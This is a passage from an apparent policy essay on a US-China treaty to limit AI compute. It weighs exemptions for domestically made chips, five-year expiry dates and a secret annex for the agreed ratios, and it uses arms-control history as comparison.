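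**Domestic production.** If the treaty exempted chips that a country makes for itself, Beijing could say that it had accepted no limit on self-reliance. Washington could reply that the exemption made little difference, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's. Even on very aggressive assumptions about Chinese factories, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's output to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. An exemption for American-made chips would help the United States less than it seems, because Taiwan makes most of the chips that American companies design.

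The weakness of this exemption is that it would leave Chinese output unlimited, and outsiders know little about its size. AI Frontiers notes that the Trump administration expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Chips last for years, so an error of that size would distort the ratio long after someone corrected it. Phillips-Robins and Tan advise officials who set export limits to decide in advance which mistake they fear more, and to choose a stricter ratio if it is underestimating China. That would help an American official defend the treaty, but a Chinese official would have to explain why the uncertainty counted against China.

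**Expiry dates.** A five-year agreement would let Washington say that it had protected the lead and Beijing say that the inequality was temporary. Congress accepted an unequal missile freeze in 1972 partly because it was short. A five-year limit would also answer, at least on paper, Salib and Goldstein's point about permanent second place. However, both countries could spend the five years building chip factories and power stations, ready to expand on the day the treaty ended. The expiry date might only postpone the race and make its start more dangerous. Five years may also be long enough for the United States to gain an advantage that China can't reverse.

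The two governments could publish a principle, such as "reciprocal limits", and put the numbers in a secret annex. Neither leader would then have to defend a ratio at home. President Kennedy made a similar arrangement in 1962, when he privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The promise stayed secret for years.

That secret was easier to keep, because the removal happened once and few people needed to know why. A compute limit would apply every day, and the companies that had to obey it would need to know it. US law requires the administration to share even secret international agreements with Congress. Brian Mast's release of confidential chip licences in November suggests that a member of Congress who disliked a secret ratio might well publish it. A leaked ratio would probably be harder to defend than a published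 one, since both governments would have to explain the number and why they had hidden it.
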